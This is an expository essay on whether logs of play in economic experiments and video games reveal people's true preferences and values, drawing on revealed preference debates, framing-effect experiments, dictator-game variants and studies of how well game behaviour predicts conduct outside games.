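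In a game, the important beliefs are often about the other players. Suppose that the numbers in the Prisoner's Dilemma matrix are only points, and that Adam's guilt at exploiting a trusting Eve would cancel out 2 of them. His payoff for playing Hawk against Dove falls from 4 to 2, and mutual Dove, at 3, becomes his favorite outcome. If *p* is the probability he assigns to Eve playing Dove, his expected payoff is 2 from Hawk and 2*p* + 1 from Dove, so he plays Hawk whenever he thinks Eve is more likely than not to play Hawk. The log would show him repeatedly refusing to cooperate, even though mutual cooperation was the outcome he wanted most. Similarly, a poker player may call because they suspect a bluff or because they like gambling.

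What people say can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. Beck quotes an example from the philosopher Francesco Guala about two neighbors who give nothing toward a Christmas fair. Tony would like the fair to happen but expects nobody else to pay, while Vince hates Christmas fairs and wouldn't contribute even if everyone else did. Tony regrets that there will be no fair, which is good evidence of what he wants. Someone who accepted only choices as evidence would have to ignore both Tony's regret and Russia's apology to Turkey for the stabbing.

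The economist Amartya Sen raised a different problem, that the available options can change the meaning of a choice. Suppose that Eve thinks it is rude to take the last apple, so she declines one when it is the last in the bowl but takes one when there are two. Her behavior makes sense, but it violates the consistency that revealed preference requires, because she chose nothing over an apple the first time and an apple over nothing the second.

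Binmore replies that the theorist has described the options badly. Taking the last apple in front of people who will disapprove is a different outcome from taking one of two, and the inconsistency disappears once the theorist lists them separately. Lehtinen answers that the theorist can separate them only if he already knows the etiquette. Eve's choices show at most that something differed between the two bowls. And if theorists may redescribe the options whenever choices look inconsistent, no choices could count as inconsistent.

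The same pattern could easily occur in a team shooter, where a player might leave the last medical kit for a wounded teammate but take one when there are two. The log may record how many kits there were, so the data includes the menu. But to understand why the player left the last kit, a reader also has to know what players think of people who take it.

Consistent choices can mislead too. Lehtinen imagines a man who loathes milk but drinks two glasses as a dinner guest because he has heard that drinking less would be very rude. The next time, he can manage only one. If the record distinguishes only between milk and no milk, his choices are consistent and suggest that he likes milk, even though he would never drink it at home. A player who bluffs in every poker game is just as consistent, but the rules make bluffing profitable every time.

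### The case for treating choices as preferences

The boldest recent defense of revealed preference among economists is a 2008 paper by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who called their approach "mindless economics". According to *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012), Gul and Pesendorfer hold that economists should test theories only against evidence about choices, that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as maximizing something.

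This is sensible for some purposes. If an economist wants to forecast how much coffee people will buy at a higher price, two theories that predict the same purchases are equally useful. The same is true for a developer who uses imitation learning to build a program that plays chess like a human.

Dietrich and List object that scientists are usually interested in more than their data. Archaeologists, for example, dig up broken pots to find out how people lived. Dietrich and List add that new kinds of evidence can become available to a science, so economists have no reason to rule out in advance the relevance of people's statements or brain measurements. Someone who studies game logs to learn about human values is using the logs as evidence of something else, as archaeologists use pots.

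The philosopher Johanna Thoma offers a more moderate defense in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* (2021). She argues that people choose in many ways, including from habit, on impulse and after long thought, and that economists can avoid taking a view about these processes if "preference" just summarizes the choices. Economists can then apply the same theory to rats and pigeons, whose psychology is presumably quite different from ours.

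Thoma also doubts that the preferences in economic models could be states of mind. A woman might drink coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To make her choices consistent, an economist has to model her as ranking very detailed options, such as coffee on a day with a meeting and tea on a day without one. She probably never formed such a ranking. Thoma holds that we infer ordinary desires, such as liking coffee and sometimes wanting to be calm, from the pattern of her choices, but denies that economists should call these desires preferences.

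Beck replies that economists can ignore the details of psychology and still treat preferences as states of mind. They can define a preference by the choices it produces in different situations, without saying how it works. If an observer sees the woman only on days without a meeting, "coffee over tea" summarizes everything she did, but it is wrong about what produces her choices, and it will mispredict what she chooses on the day of her next meeting. A log of competitive play is limited in a similar way, since the score rewards the same things in every game.

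The argument from belief is harder for a defender to answer. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, responds by accepting what she calls a limited mentalism, on which economists have to consider beliefs when they describe a person's options but not when they define preference. On this view, Sam chose a spoonful of what Sam took to be avocado, so the choice reveals nothing about wasabi. The description of an option should include any feature the person perceives that would change the choice. Beck objects that a feature changes a person's choice because the person cares about it, so the economist has to know the person's motives to decide which features to include, and Thoma has only renamed those motives.

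That objection may be too quick. An economist could learn that meetings matter by watching the woman on days with and without them, and wouldn't need a theory of why. But the method only works if the observed situations differ in the relevant way. If every recorded lie occurred in a game that rewards lying, the record can't show whether the player would have lied without the reward. So a log from one game may be inadequate even by Thoma's standards.

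Critics also object that if preferences were choices, they could not explain choices. "She chose falafel because she preferred it" would mean that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection rests on a mistaken view of explanation, and that a theory can explain by unifying many facts. Beck considers a related defense, on which one choice causes another, and asks what would happen if something changed only the first choice. Suppose a chess player's mouse slips and moves the wrong piece. The player still wants to win, and the next moves are attempts to repair the damage. The player's aim explains those moves better than the slip does. Beck's argument is weaker against the view that explanation is unification. "This player tries to win" does unify a thousand games, but it leaves open why the player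 wants to win.

Guala takes a position in between, treating preferences as dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs and can have many causes. Hausman still calls revealed preference theory "completely untenable" in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024).

### What a defender can keep

These arguments leave the research program mostly intact. Beck accepts that its tools can help economists infer preferences when combined with other evidence, and Lehtinen doesn't object to estimating preferences from choices as long as nobody treats the result as guaranteed. The arguments do much more to weaken the thesis that only choices count as evidence, because the beliefs needed to interpret a choice are often missing from the record of choices.

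A defender can also keep a narrow version of the thesis that preferences are choices. In *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends ascribing preferences "with a view only to capturing choice behaviour in our context of interest". Which states of mind explain that behaviour is a separate question. On this view, the person playing Russia in spring 1901 did prefer sending Turkey a false promise to sending an honest message, on that board and under those rules. This is hard to object to, but the preference is about a message in a game of Diplomacy. Lying to a colleague is a different option, and the log contains no choices about it.

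The defender can't leave out the details about the board and the rules, because Binmore's answer to Sen relied on such details. If taking the last apple when others are present is a different option from taking one of two apples, then lying in a game that rewards lies is a different option from lying at work. The descriptions that make the choices consistent also limit the preference to the game.

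About half of inexperienced players cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, and some economists say this is because the players care about one another's welfare. Binmore objects that behavior in this experiment changes markedly as people gain experience, so a utility function fitted to a beginner's choices will fail to predict how the same person plays later, let alone in a different game. By that standard, someone who infers greed or dishonesty from a game log should be able to predict what the player will do in other settings.

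## Do people choose differently when only the label or the options change?

A player's choices should be easiest to predict when only the name of the game changes and the rules and money stay the same. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, tried this with American college students playing several rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Half heard it called the Community Game, and half heard it called the Wall Street Game.

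Matthew O'Brien (2013) reports in *These 2 Words Will Make You More Selfish*, an article in *The Atlantic*, that 67% of the students cooperated under the first name and 33% under the second. The name affected cooperation in the first round, before anyone had seen a partner's move, and over the whole game. Liberman and colleagues again found a large effect of the name in a second experiment, with Israeli pilots and their instructors.

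Liberman and colleagues also had people predict how the players would behave. Predictions based on a player's reputation failed to distinguish those who cooperated from those who didn't, and the predictors greatly underestimated the effect of the game's name. From a further questionnaire, Liberman and colleagues concluded that this mistake is general. Someone who reads a log of the Wall Street Game will probably make it too, and attribute the effect of two words in the instructions to the players' characters.

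### Selfishness or suspicion?

Hearing "Wall Street" could have changed what the students expected each other to do without changing their preferences. O'Brien instead concluded that it made them twice as selfish. The guilty Adam plays Dove only when he thinks Eve is more likely than not to do the same. If "Wall Street" leads him to put that chance at 40% and "Community" at 60%, he plays Hawk under the first name and Dove under the second, even though his feelings about Eve are the same.

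If Eve has the same conscience, mutual Dove and mutual Hawk are both equilibria. A name that both players have heard can then influence which one they reach.

To separate the two explanations, Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) called a Prisoner's Dilemma either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game. More people cooperated when it was called the Community Game. The difference disappeared when only one of the two players controlled her own move, and also when the players moved in turn. Mollerstrom, a member of the team, also describes the experiment in a Harvard thesis.

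If the friendly name made people want to cooperate, it should have worked in those versions too. The result makes sense if the name instead changes what players expect each other to do. When Eve moves second, she has already seen Adam's move, so she doesn't have to guess. Her conscience leads her to answer Dove with Dove and Hawk with Hawk, so an Adam who knows this about her can safely open with Dove, whatever the game is called.

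In *Do People Care about Social Context?*, Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) used the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide some money and the other has no say. The dictator doesn't have to predict anyone's move, so a label should matter only if it changes what the dictator wants. They found that labels made no difference. A null result is weaker evidence than a positive one, but three null results in different set-ups make a decent case that labels work by changing players' beliefs about what others will do.

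On this account, people's behavior can change a lot while their values stay the same. A reward-learning program that ignored beliefs would have to attribute the change to preferences. It would infer that the people in the Wall Street log care less about others than the people in the Community log, although the experimenters chose who heard which name. A program that modeled beliefs could fit both logs with the same values, given some evidence of what the players expected.

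Preferences and beliefs aren't always separable. Someone who hates letting people down will want to cooperate more if the game's name suggests that the others are counting on it. The belief then changes the motive, so a learner would need to know both what players expect others to do and what they think others expect of them.

### When the friendly name does nothing, or backfires

The effect of labels is also less reliable than the first experiment suggested. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold and colleagues, 2023) lists eleven earlier experiments. The original experiment found a gap of about 35 percentage points with 48 players, while Ellingsen and colleagues found 18.5 points with 448. Several other teams found no clear effect, and in one small experiment people cooperated about 9 points less in a "Community" game than in a "Banker" game. Labels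 probably affect the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, but by less than the famous figures suggest.

Bernold and colleagues ran their own experiment on 188 people in Zurich, using a public goods game. Each member of a group of four got 20 points and could put any number of them into a shared account. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.6 and split it equally, so each point in the account returned 0.4 points to the person who contributed it and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Depending on the session, the game was called the Community Game, Wall Street Game, Environment Game or just Game.

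When people played once, the title made no detectable difference. They contributed 11.2 points on average in the Community Game and 11.5 in the Wall Street Game, and they expected about the same from one another. Participants also stated how much they would contribute for each average amount the others might give, so they didn't have to guess what the others would do. Here the Wall Street group was, if anything, slightly more generous.

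The titles did matter when people played ten rounds, with new groups each time. Contributions started at similar levels under every title, but in the Wall Street Game they then fell from 10.5 to 4.6 points. Over all ten rounds, they averaged 7.4 in the Wall Street Game and 11.2 in the Community Game. Expectations followed the same pattern, averaging 9.0 and 11.9. An analyst who saw only the first round might therefore infer that the title is irrelevant, while one who saw only the tenth might infer that the Wall Street players are much stingier people. However, there were only two sessions per title, and players in a session reacted to one another, so a few stingy people early on could have lowered contributions across a whole session.

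Before these games, everyone had answered 15 questions about dividing money between themselves and a stranger. Psychologists use the answers to measure how much weight a person gives to someone else's income. The titles barely affected the answers, which again suggests that they didn't change people's underlying preferences. But the measure predicted behavior better under some titles than others. In the single game, its correlation with people's contributions was 0.64 under the Community title, 0.51 under the neutral one and only 0.21 under Wall Street.

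This matters for game logs because the same concern for others can be visible in play under one name and nearly invisible under another. Even a name that doesn't sound competitive can hide it, since the correlation under the Environment title was just 0.25. The figures also qualify the finding that reputation predicts nothing. A direct measure of how people treat strangers did predict cooperation under some names, so the people making predictions in the 2004 experiments may have been relying on bad information about the players, rather than on traits that don't exist.

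Bernold and colleagues suggest that the Community title made people who already cared about others more inclined to act on that concern. People whose answers marked them as prosocial still gave 67% of their points in the last round of the Community Game, compared with 28.5% in the Wall Street Game, while more self-interested people cut their contributions under every title. If that is the explanation, labels affect which of a person's existing concerns influence the decision, as well as shifting expectations.

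Edward Cartwright and Michalis Drouvelis studied games in which one player contributes first and the others see the amount before deciding. They varied the name of the game and whether the roles were called "leader" and "followers" or "first mover" and "second movers". In a working paper, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), they reported that people contributed more when the game was called Wall Street than Community. The difference disappeared once they accounted for players' beliefs, including beliefs about what others believed.

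The published version, Cartwright and Drouvelis (2024), *Social framing effects in leadership by example*, reports two studies and reaches a different conclusion. Contributions were lowest when the game was called Community and the roles were first and second mover, mainly because the people who went first gave less and the others then gave less too. Beliefs were strongly related to contributions, but this time the labels still had an effect after the researchers controlled for beliefs. The labels may have changed what people wanted, or the belief questions may have measured expectations too roughly to account for the full effect of beliefs. Either way, we can't assume that a warm-sounding name makes people kinder, or that a label has no effect when players move in turn.

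A commercial game has a title, a story, artwork and a tutorial, and any of these could work as a label. *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game* mentions a 1974 experiment in which people cooperated more when they thought a game represented international negotiations rather than economic bargaining. Levitt and List (2007) write in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Reveal About the Real World?* that people play differently when the instructions say "partners" instead of "opponents".

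Players can also supply their own label. Levitt and List describe how the Orma, a people in Kenya, recognized a public goods game as being like the *harambee*, a collection that households pay into when the community builds a school or a road. They gave generously in the game. Someone reading only a log of the contributions would not know what the Orma thought they were contributing to.

### An option to take

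The dictator game seems to measure generosity well, because the giver has nothing to gain or fear from the other player. Usually more than 60% of people give something, and the average gift is about a fifth of the money. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, tested whether people would still be this generous if the available options changed.

List put University of Maryland students in two rooms. Everyone got $5, and those in the first room, the dictators, got another $5. In the standard version, dictators could pass some or all of the extra $5 to a stranger in the second room. In two others, they could also take money from the stranger, up to $1 or up to $5. In the last version, the students first spent half an hour sorting mail for a charity, and List told them they had earned their $10 or $5 this way. Each student played only one version.

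| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 given |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 given |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | $2.48 taken |
| Give or take up to $5, with earned money | 47 | 6% | $1.00 taken |

In the third version, the median dictator took $4.50. With earned money, two-thirds of the dictators neither gave nor took.

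Bardsley (2008) had independently found the same pattern in *Dictator game giving*. In the version closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units of money or take up to two. Here too, people were less willing to give when they could also take.

These results count against the idea that a dictator simply ranks the possible divisions of the money. Suppose a student in the standard version gives $1 because she prefers $9 for herself and $6 for the stranger to $10 and $5. Both divisions are still available when an option to take $1 is added. In the usual economic models of generosity, someone who gives because she dislikes the gap between the two amounts would find $11 and $4 even worse than $10 and $5. She should ignore the new option and give her dollar as before, so the share of givers should stay at about 71%.

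A ranking that puts taking $1 first, giving $1 second and doing nothing last would fit the first two rows of the table. The data can't strictly rule it out, because each student saw only one version, but it is hard to imagine many people holding it. So no believable fixed ranking of the amounts fits the logs from all the versions.

Levitt and List have a model that can fit them. They write a person's utility as

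*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*)

where *a* is the action, *v* the stakes, *n* the social norms that apply and *s* how closely others are watching. *W* is the value of the money and *M* is the moral cost or benefit of the action. Suppose that a student with no option to take feels that keeping everything would be as bad as losing $1.50. Giving $1 costs her only $1, so she gives. Once taking is possible, keeping her own money feels much more decent, as bad as losing 50 cents, while taking a dollar would feel as bad as losing $2. Giving now costs her $1, keeping costs 50 cents and taking costs a net $1, so she keeps her money. She has the same moral outlook throughout, but giving nothing was the greediest thing she could do in the first game and a moderate choice in the second.

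Binmore could keep the fixed ranking as he did with Sen's last apple, by counting "giving nothing when I could have robbed you" as a separate outcome. But Lehtinen's reply about etiquette would apply here too.

### Why did the givers stop giving?

List prefers an explanation based on norms. When an experimenter hands someone money and asks whether they would like to share it, a gift seems to be expected. Adding an option to take money suggests that other behavior is acceptable. List also considers signaling, in which people give to avoid looking completely selfish to others or to themselves. If taking is possible, a dictator can show restraint by not taking, without giving any money away.

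Bardsley suggests that the giving may be an artefact of the experiment. Participants try to work out what the researcher wants, and a game in which the only possible action is giving makes that obvious. He also considers the possibility that people evaluate an option differently depending on what else is available, but he thinks the data favor the artefact explanation.

If the students were just obliging the experimenter, the standard game never measured generosity, and its logs are of little use for learning what they value. If they were following a norm, the logs are evidence of what they thought decent people do in that situation, which is different from how much they care about a stranger's income.

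Being watched seems to explain some of the giving. Levitt and List cite an experiment in which 46% of dictators gave at least $3 out of $10 under normal conditions, but only 16% did when the experimenter couldn't tell who had given what. They acknowledge that two later or related experiments cast doubt on this result. A player whose username appears beside every move is more like the dictators whose choices the experimenter could see.

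People can behave very differently when there is more to take. *Selfish to the Masses* describes the Big Robber Game, in which half of 640 participants could steal up to half of the earnings of 16 other people, or about 100 euros. They did so "ruthlessly and overwhelmingly", although the same sample also played the dictator game and similar games, which researchers often use to show that people are generous. The robbers also faced larger sums and many victims at once, so the option to take wasn't the only difference between the games.

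*Dictator Giving When Recipients Can Opt Out* (Abraham and Krčál, 2026), a working paper from the University of Reading, tests whether the artificiality of the dictator game is to blame. Abraham and Krčál point out that people almost never receive a windfall with a request to share it with a stranger, so they have no familiar norm to follow. In real life, someone who needs help usually asks for it. The experiment therefore let some recipients decide whether to enter the game, while a random device decided for the others. The 144 dictators were all students in the Czech city of Brno. Each started with 15 euros, and each recipient started with 5.

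With passive recipients, the earlier effect reappeared. The share of dictators who gave something fell from 64% when they could only give to 42% when they could also take. Abraham and Krčál cite an earlier replication by another team in which the share fell from 74% to 34%. With recipients who chose to enter, it fell only from 50% to 43%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Abraham and Krčál conclude that the opt-in game may be a steadier measure of concern for others. They may be right, but their evidence is thin, because the difference between the two drops was not statistically significant. The reason the drop shrank is also slightly discouraging. When taking wasn't possible, fewer people gave to recipients who had opted in than to those who hadn't, while people gave to both groups about equally often when taking was possible.

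Their data also count somewhat against the explanation from norms and expectations. After choosing, the dictators guessed what the recipients had expected from them. In the versions that allowed taking, they thought that passive recipients expected to lose about 70 cents and that recipients who had opted in expected to gain about a euro. Yet the dictators treated both groups nearly the same, so their beliefs about what recipients expected can't fully explain their choices, at least in this small sample.

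The problem may not show up in a log from a single game, because the rules usually keep the options fixed. Someone with only the first row of List's table could fit a stable taste for generosity to it and have no reason to doubt the result. Imagine a survival game with two kinds of server. On one, players can give ammunition to strangers, and on the other, players can also rob strangers. If gifts are rarer on the second kind, its players may look less generous, even if many pass an unguarded backpack every day and leave it alone. Their restraint won't appear in the log unless it records their chances to steal.

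## Does conduct in a game match conduct outside it?

People who share money in a game may keep it when the game has a different name or offers different options, so either choice is unlikely to be a good guide to how they behave elsewhere. Researchers can test this directly by watching the same people play a game and then do something else.

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, compared conduct in games with conduct outside them for 363 people at the London School of Economics. On the first day, they answered a questionnaire about past good deeds, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second day, they played seven short games for money, including versions of the dictator game and the public goods game. They also played an ultimatum game, a bargaining game like Weibull's. In a trust game, the first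 player sent money to the second, the experimenters tripled it, and the second player decided how much to send back. On the third day, everyone did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and small change, and left the laboratory one at a time.

Outside, each participant encountered a situation that the researchers had staged. Some met a research assistant who needed help carrying two bulky but light boxes to the basement, and 88% helped. Others met someone whose phone battery had run out, and 70% lent him their phone. The rest met someone collecting money, and 58% gave when the money was for a children's charity, 33% when it was for an environmental charity and 50% when it was for the laboratory's own research fund.

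Almost nothing people did in the games predicted what they did outside. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez calculated 48 correlations between game decisions and conduct outside, and only one was statistically significant, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. Game decisions predicted answers to the questionnaire about past good deeds slightly better, but even there no significant correlation was above 0.2, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 (or −1) means a perfect one.

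Yet the same people were fairly consistent from one game to the next. Most of the correlations among their game decisions were significant, and some were above 0.4. To anyone who had only the game records, some players would have seemed generous and others selfish, but it would have been wrong to expect them to behave the same way in the corridor.

Each scene involved only 44 to 73 people, too few to detect a weak relationship reliably, so pooled results are more informative. The published version, Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019), *On the external validity of social preference games*, added a meta-analysis of earlier studies. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, report that 39.7% of the correlations in those studies were significant, with an average correlation of 0.14 across them all. For the London experiment, Safra, Lettinga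 and colleagues (2022), in *Variability in repeated economic games*, give a figure of 0.03. The average of 0.14 may be too high, because researchers are more likely to submit positive results than negative ones, and journals are more likely to publish them.

Suppose someone guesses from a person's play whether that person is more or less generous than the median person outside the game. If both measures follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.14, the guess will be right 54 or 55 times in 100, compared with 50 for a coin toss.

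### Is the game to blame?

Games may not be unusually bad predictors of conduct outside them. Wang and Navarro-Martinez gave participants two chances to be kind outside the laboratory. A woman in a campus square asked them to donate to charity, and some weeks later they received an email with a link to volunteering opportunities. Among 366 people, the correlation between donating and showing an interest in volunteering was 0.02.

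Suppose these two acts have only a general disposition to be kind in common, and both depend on it equally. The correlation between the acts is then the square of the correlation between the disposition and either act. Since √0.02 is about 0.14, even a perfect measure of kindness would have a correlation of only 0.14 with each act. This equals the average in the meta-analysis by coincidence, and 366 people are too few to measure a correlation so precisely. But we should clearly expect even a good test of character to have a low correlation with a single act.

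Single acts depend heavily on accidents, such as whether someone is late for a train. Averaging over many acts lets the accidents cancel out. If any two acts have a correlation of *r*, whether they happen in the game or outside it, and we average *k* acts of each kind, then the two averages have a correlation of

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.02 and *k* = 100, *R* is about 0.67. This looks promising for game logs, which can contain thousands of actions by one player.

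However, the formula assumes that a player's acts in the game correlate no more strongly with one another than with acts outside it, and in London they correlated much more strongly. If game decisions have a correlation of 0.4 with one another but only 0.02 with acts outside, averaging 100 of each gives a correlation of about 0.18. Someone who thinks that lying is half the fun of Diplomacy will lie in the hundredth game as readily as in the first. More games therefore measure that attitude to Diplomacy better, but add very little information about the player's honesty at work.

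To test whether repetition helps, Safra and colleagues had 275 people in the UK play 16 trust games in each of ten sessions over three weeks. Their play varied considerably over time, but their answers to a questionnaire about trusting other people were stable. Average play across all the sessions was associated with the questionnaire answers, but so was play in the first session alone. The partners were computer programs, and players saw the probability that each one would share the proceeds, so some of the variation may reflect willingness to gamble rather than trust in others.

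### Making the game more like life

Wang and Navarro-Martinez also tried to make the dictator game a better predictor. In the standard version, people divided €5 with another participant. The researchers then replaced the other participant with a charity, made people work for the money, and finally had someone ask for the donation face to face. A few days after playing, participants met the charity collector in the square.

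| Version of the game | Correlation with donating in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
|---|---|---|
| Give to another participant | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Give to a charity | about 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Give earned money to a charity | about 0.58 | −0.04 |
| Give earned money to a charity, face to face | 0.65 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 0.65 is very high for two separate behaviors. Most of the improvement came from making people earn the money. When the experimenters provided it, people who would later give nothing in the square gave the charity an average of €1.96. List's dictators also behaved differently when they had earned their money. With a windfall, it may be hard to tell generous people from people who don't regard the money as theirs.

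The changes that improved the prediction of donations did not improve the prediction of volunteering. The last version of the game closely resembled the scene in the square, so its success shows that people act similarly in similar situations. Personality questionnaires predicted no better than the standard game, and none of their correlations with either behavior was larger than 0.15.

How well a game log predicts behavior elsewhere therefore depends heavily on how closely the game resembles the other situation. A record of someone's poker games for money might help predict how they bet on horses, but it would be a poor basis for predicting whether they return a lost wallet, even though that also involves money.

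### Doctors, voters and Fijian villagers

Some studies do find that play predicts important choices. In Li, Casalino and colleagues (2022), *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, 284 American doctors each made 50 decisions about dividing money between themselves and an anonymous stranger. The cost of giving varied. Sometimes a doctor had to give up more than one token to give the stranger one token, and sometimes less. Li and colleagues then fitted a utility function to each doctor's choices:

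*u* = [α*x*^ρ + (1 − α)*y*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *x* is the doctor's own payment and *y* is the stranger's. The number α measures selfishness and is 1 for someone who cares only about their own payment and ½ for someone who gives both people equal weight. ρ measures how a person trades off equality against the total payment. Someone with a high ρ gives more when giving is cheap, which increases the total, while someone with a low ρ tries to keep the two payments close together.

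About 32% of the doctors gave the stranger at least as much weight as themselves, compared with 15 to 17% of the general public, of well-paid graduates and of medical students. Li and colleagues cite earlier studies that offer more direct evidence about conduct outside the game. Medical students who played less altruistically were more likely to choose high-income specialties and less likely to plan to work in areas short of doctors. In a sample of the American public, people who favored equality in the game were more likely to have voted for Barack Obama in 2012. Students who favored efficiency in the game were more likely to take jobs in the private sector.

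These findings are compatible with the low average in the meta-analysis. Fifty decisions at different prices provide a much better measurement than one decision at one price. People also think for a long time about their career plans, whereas a donation in a corridor may depend on who is in a hurry. But the medical students reported their own plans, which some of them will change, and a clear pattern across hundreds of students can still be a poor predictor for any one of them. Comparing doctors with other people also doesn't show that the most altruistic players treat their patients best.

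Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2020), in *Preferences and constraints*, question whether a mismatch with daily life counts against a game. In daily life people often can't act as they would like, for example because they have nothing to spare or because their neighbors expect them to share whenever someone asks. An anonymous game with someone else's money removes some of these pressures, so it may reveal a private preference that ordinary conduct hides.

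One of the team, Gervais, designed games for villagers in Fiji in which players saw photographs of people from their community and decided whom to give money to, take money from or punish. Almost all the players gave reasons that fitted what Gervais had observed in the village, such as helping the weak. They were also two to three times as likely as people who played the usual anonymous games in neighboring communities to relate the games to their daily lives. But they punished one another more than Gervais's observations of village life suggested, probably because their decisions were confidential.

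It isn't clear whether the punishments the villagers chose in private or their restraint in public better represents their values. A villager who wants to punish a rich neighbor may, on reflection, be glad that village life prevents it. That villager values the peace more than the punishment. Fear and habit also influence conduct outside the game, so it is an imperfect standard for judging a log. But it does at least include situations with real and lasting consequences.

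Researchers also disagree about what the games should predict. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, call the question of how well such games generalize "largely unresolved". In a review of 52 papers from leading economics journals, they found 46 different real-world settings that the games supposedly resemble, including tipping, taxation and sibling rivalry. Without an agreed list, researchers can decide after seeing the results whether a game was meant to predict a behavior, which lets them dismiss failed predictions and find analogies to explain successful ones.

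### Do experts bring their skills with them?

Competitive players offer a different test because some have practiced strategic games for years. In many such games, players need to be unpredictable. A soccer player who always shoots penalties to the left will soon face goalkeepers who always dive that way. In equilibrium, players mix their moves in particular proportions, with no pattern an opponent could exploit.

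In *Experientia docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) brought professional soccer players into a laboratory to play a two-choice game with the same structure as a penalty kick. The professionals played very close to the equilibrium, while college students were far from it. The two groups differed by the same amount in a four-choice game that none of them had played before. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that the professionals had transferred a skill from the field to the laboratory.

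In *Does Experience Teach?*, Wooders (2010) reexamined the same data and disagreed. Professionals who chose an option unusually often in the first half of the session tended to choose it less often in the second, so their totals made their play look better than it was. An opponent who noticed the change could have exploited it.

Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, ran similar games with students, bridge professionals, poker players and American soccer players. They recruited 130 poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker, who played an average of 25 hours a week. Eleven had won a major tournament event. In one game, the equilibrium was to play a red card two-thirds of the time. Students played red 61% of the time and poker players 56%, so the poker players were further from the equilibrium despite having more practice at bluffing.

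The poker players might have deviated from correct play because they expected their opponents to make mistakes. To check, Levitt and colleagues had some of them play a computer and told them it would exploit any deviation. They still played incorrectly. Against another computer that chose red or black with equal probability, they won 50.9% of the money when the best strategy would have won 75%.

The soccer players did no better. Levitt and colleagues asked 12 of them whether the four-card game reminded them of any other game, and none mentioned penalty kicks. When the researchers asked the other players directly about penalties, only five saw a clear resemblance. This suggests the players didn't use their skill because they didn't recognize that the situation called for it.

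The Spanish professionals played more rounds than the Americans, in a university laboratory and against people from other teams. The Americans played teammates in their own locker rooms, without screens to hide the backs of their cards. Any of these differences might partly explain why the results differ. But together with Wooders's reanalysis, the American results make it hard to argue that experts reliably use this skill outside their game.

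These experiments concern skill rather than values, so a poker player's failure to randomize in a hotel suite reveals nothing about their honesty. The experiments bear on values only by analogy. If people fail to use a well-practiced skill because a new situation doesn't remind them of the old one, they may also leave habits of deception behind when they stop playing Diplomacy. The analogy could easily fail, because a player has to see that a new game resembles penalty kicks before using a penalty taker's skill in it, while a kind person can notice that someone is hurt without being reminded of anything.

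### Moral choices in story games

Many video games with a story let players choose whether to help, rob or kill the characters they meet, so researchers can use them to study moral choices directly. In *Mirrored morality* (2012), Weaver and Lewis had 75 people complete a questionnaire about their moral concerns and then play the first act of *Fallout 3*, a role-playing game. The researchers recorded the play and coded every moral decision. Most players treated the game's characters as they might treat real people, and players' questionnaire answers predicted their choices. Players who behaved badly felt more guilt but enjoyed the game just as much.

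This is evidence that people bring their moral attitudes into a game. It is weaker evidence about their conduct outside the game, because the comparison is with what players said about morality, not with how they act there. Filling in the questionnaire first may also have put them in a moral frame of mind.

A team at Macquarie University in Australia built a game, *The Great Fire*, to see how scores affect such choices. The player is Frankie, an usher in a small-town cinema in the 1940s who has to deal with a murderous psychopath. Ryan, McEwan and colleagues (2023) describe eight main decisions in the game. Frankie can steal from a sleeping man, kick a dog for no reason, let one child die to save three others, or shoot the villain after his capture instead of waiting for the police.

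Players of a version without any score tended to choose what most people would consider right. Formosa, Ryan and colleagues (2021), in *Morality Meters and Their Impacts on Moral Choices in Videogames*, report that in every decision but one, most of the 42 students who played this version chose the expected option. They split evenly over whether Frankie should kill his or her boss to save three strangers.

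In other versions, the screen displayed a "morality meter" that labeled each option as worth 15 points of good or 15 points of evil. The researchers gave some players sensible labels and reversed the labels for others, so that kicking the dog earned 15 points of good. Ryan and colleagues found that players mostly ignored the meter when the right choice was clear, even if it labeled stealing as good. When the choice was hard, players tended to follow the meter, provided it had matched their own judgment earlier in the game.

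Players also followed the majority on hard choices when the screen showed what percentage of earlier players had picked each option. Commercial games sometimes publish such figures too. *Detroit: Become Human* displays them after each chapter, which might influence what its players do in later chapters or on a second attempt. A log of hard choices from a game like this may therefore partly reflect what players believed other people had done.

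Some players followed the bad advice. In *Good vs evil* (Thwaites, 2023), an article from the university, Malcolm Ryan says that about 10% of players will always choose to steal. The article describes them as people who will do anything to win, but that goes beyond the evidence. The money could help Frankie, so some may have stolen to do better in the game. Others may have been curious about what would happen or may have decided that Frankie was a thief.

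The meter also moved as far for 15 points of evil as for 15 points of good, and neither brought the player closer to winning, so players lost nothing by ignoring it. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether people obey a label that contradicts their judgment, but it shows little about whether they would give up a victory to do what they think is right.

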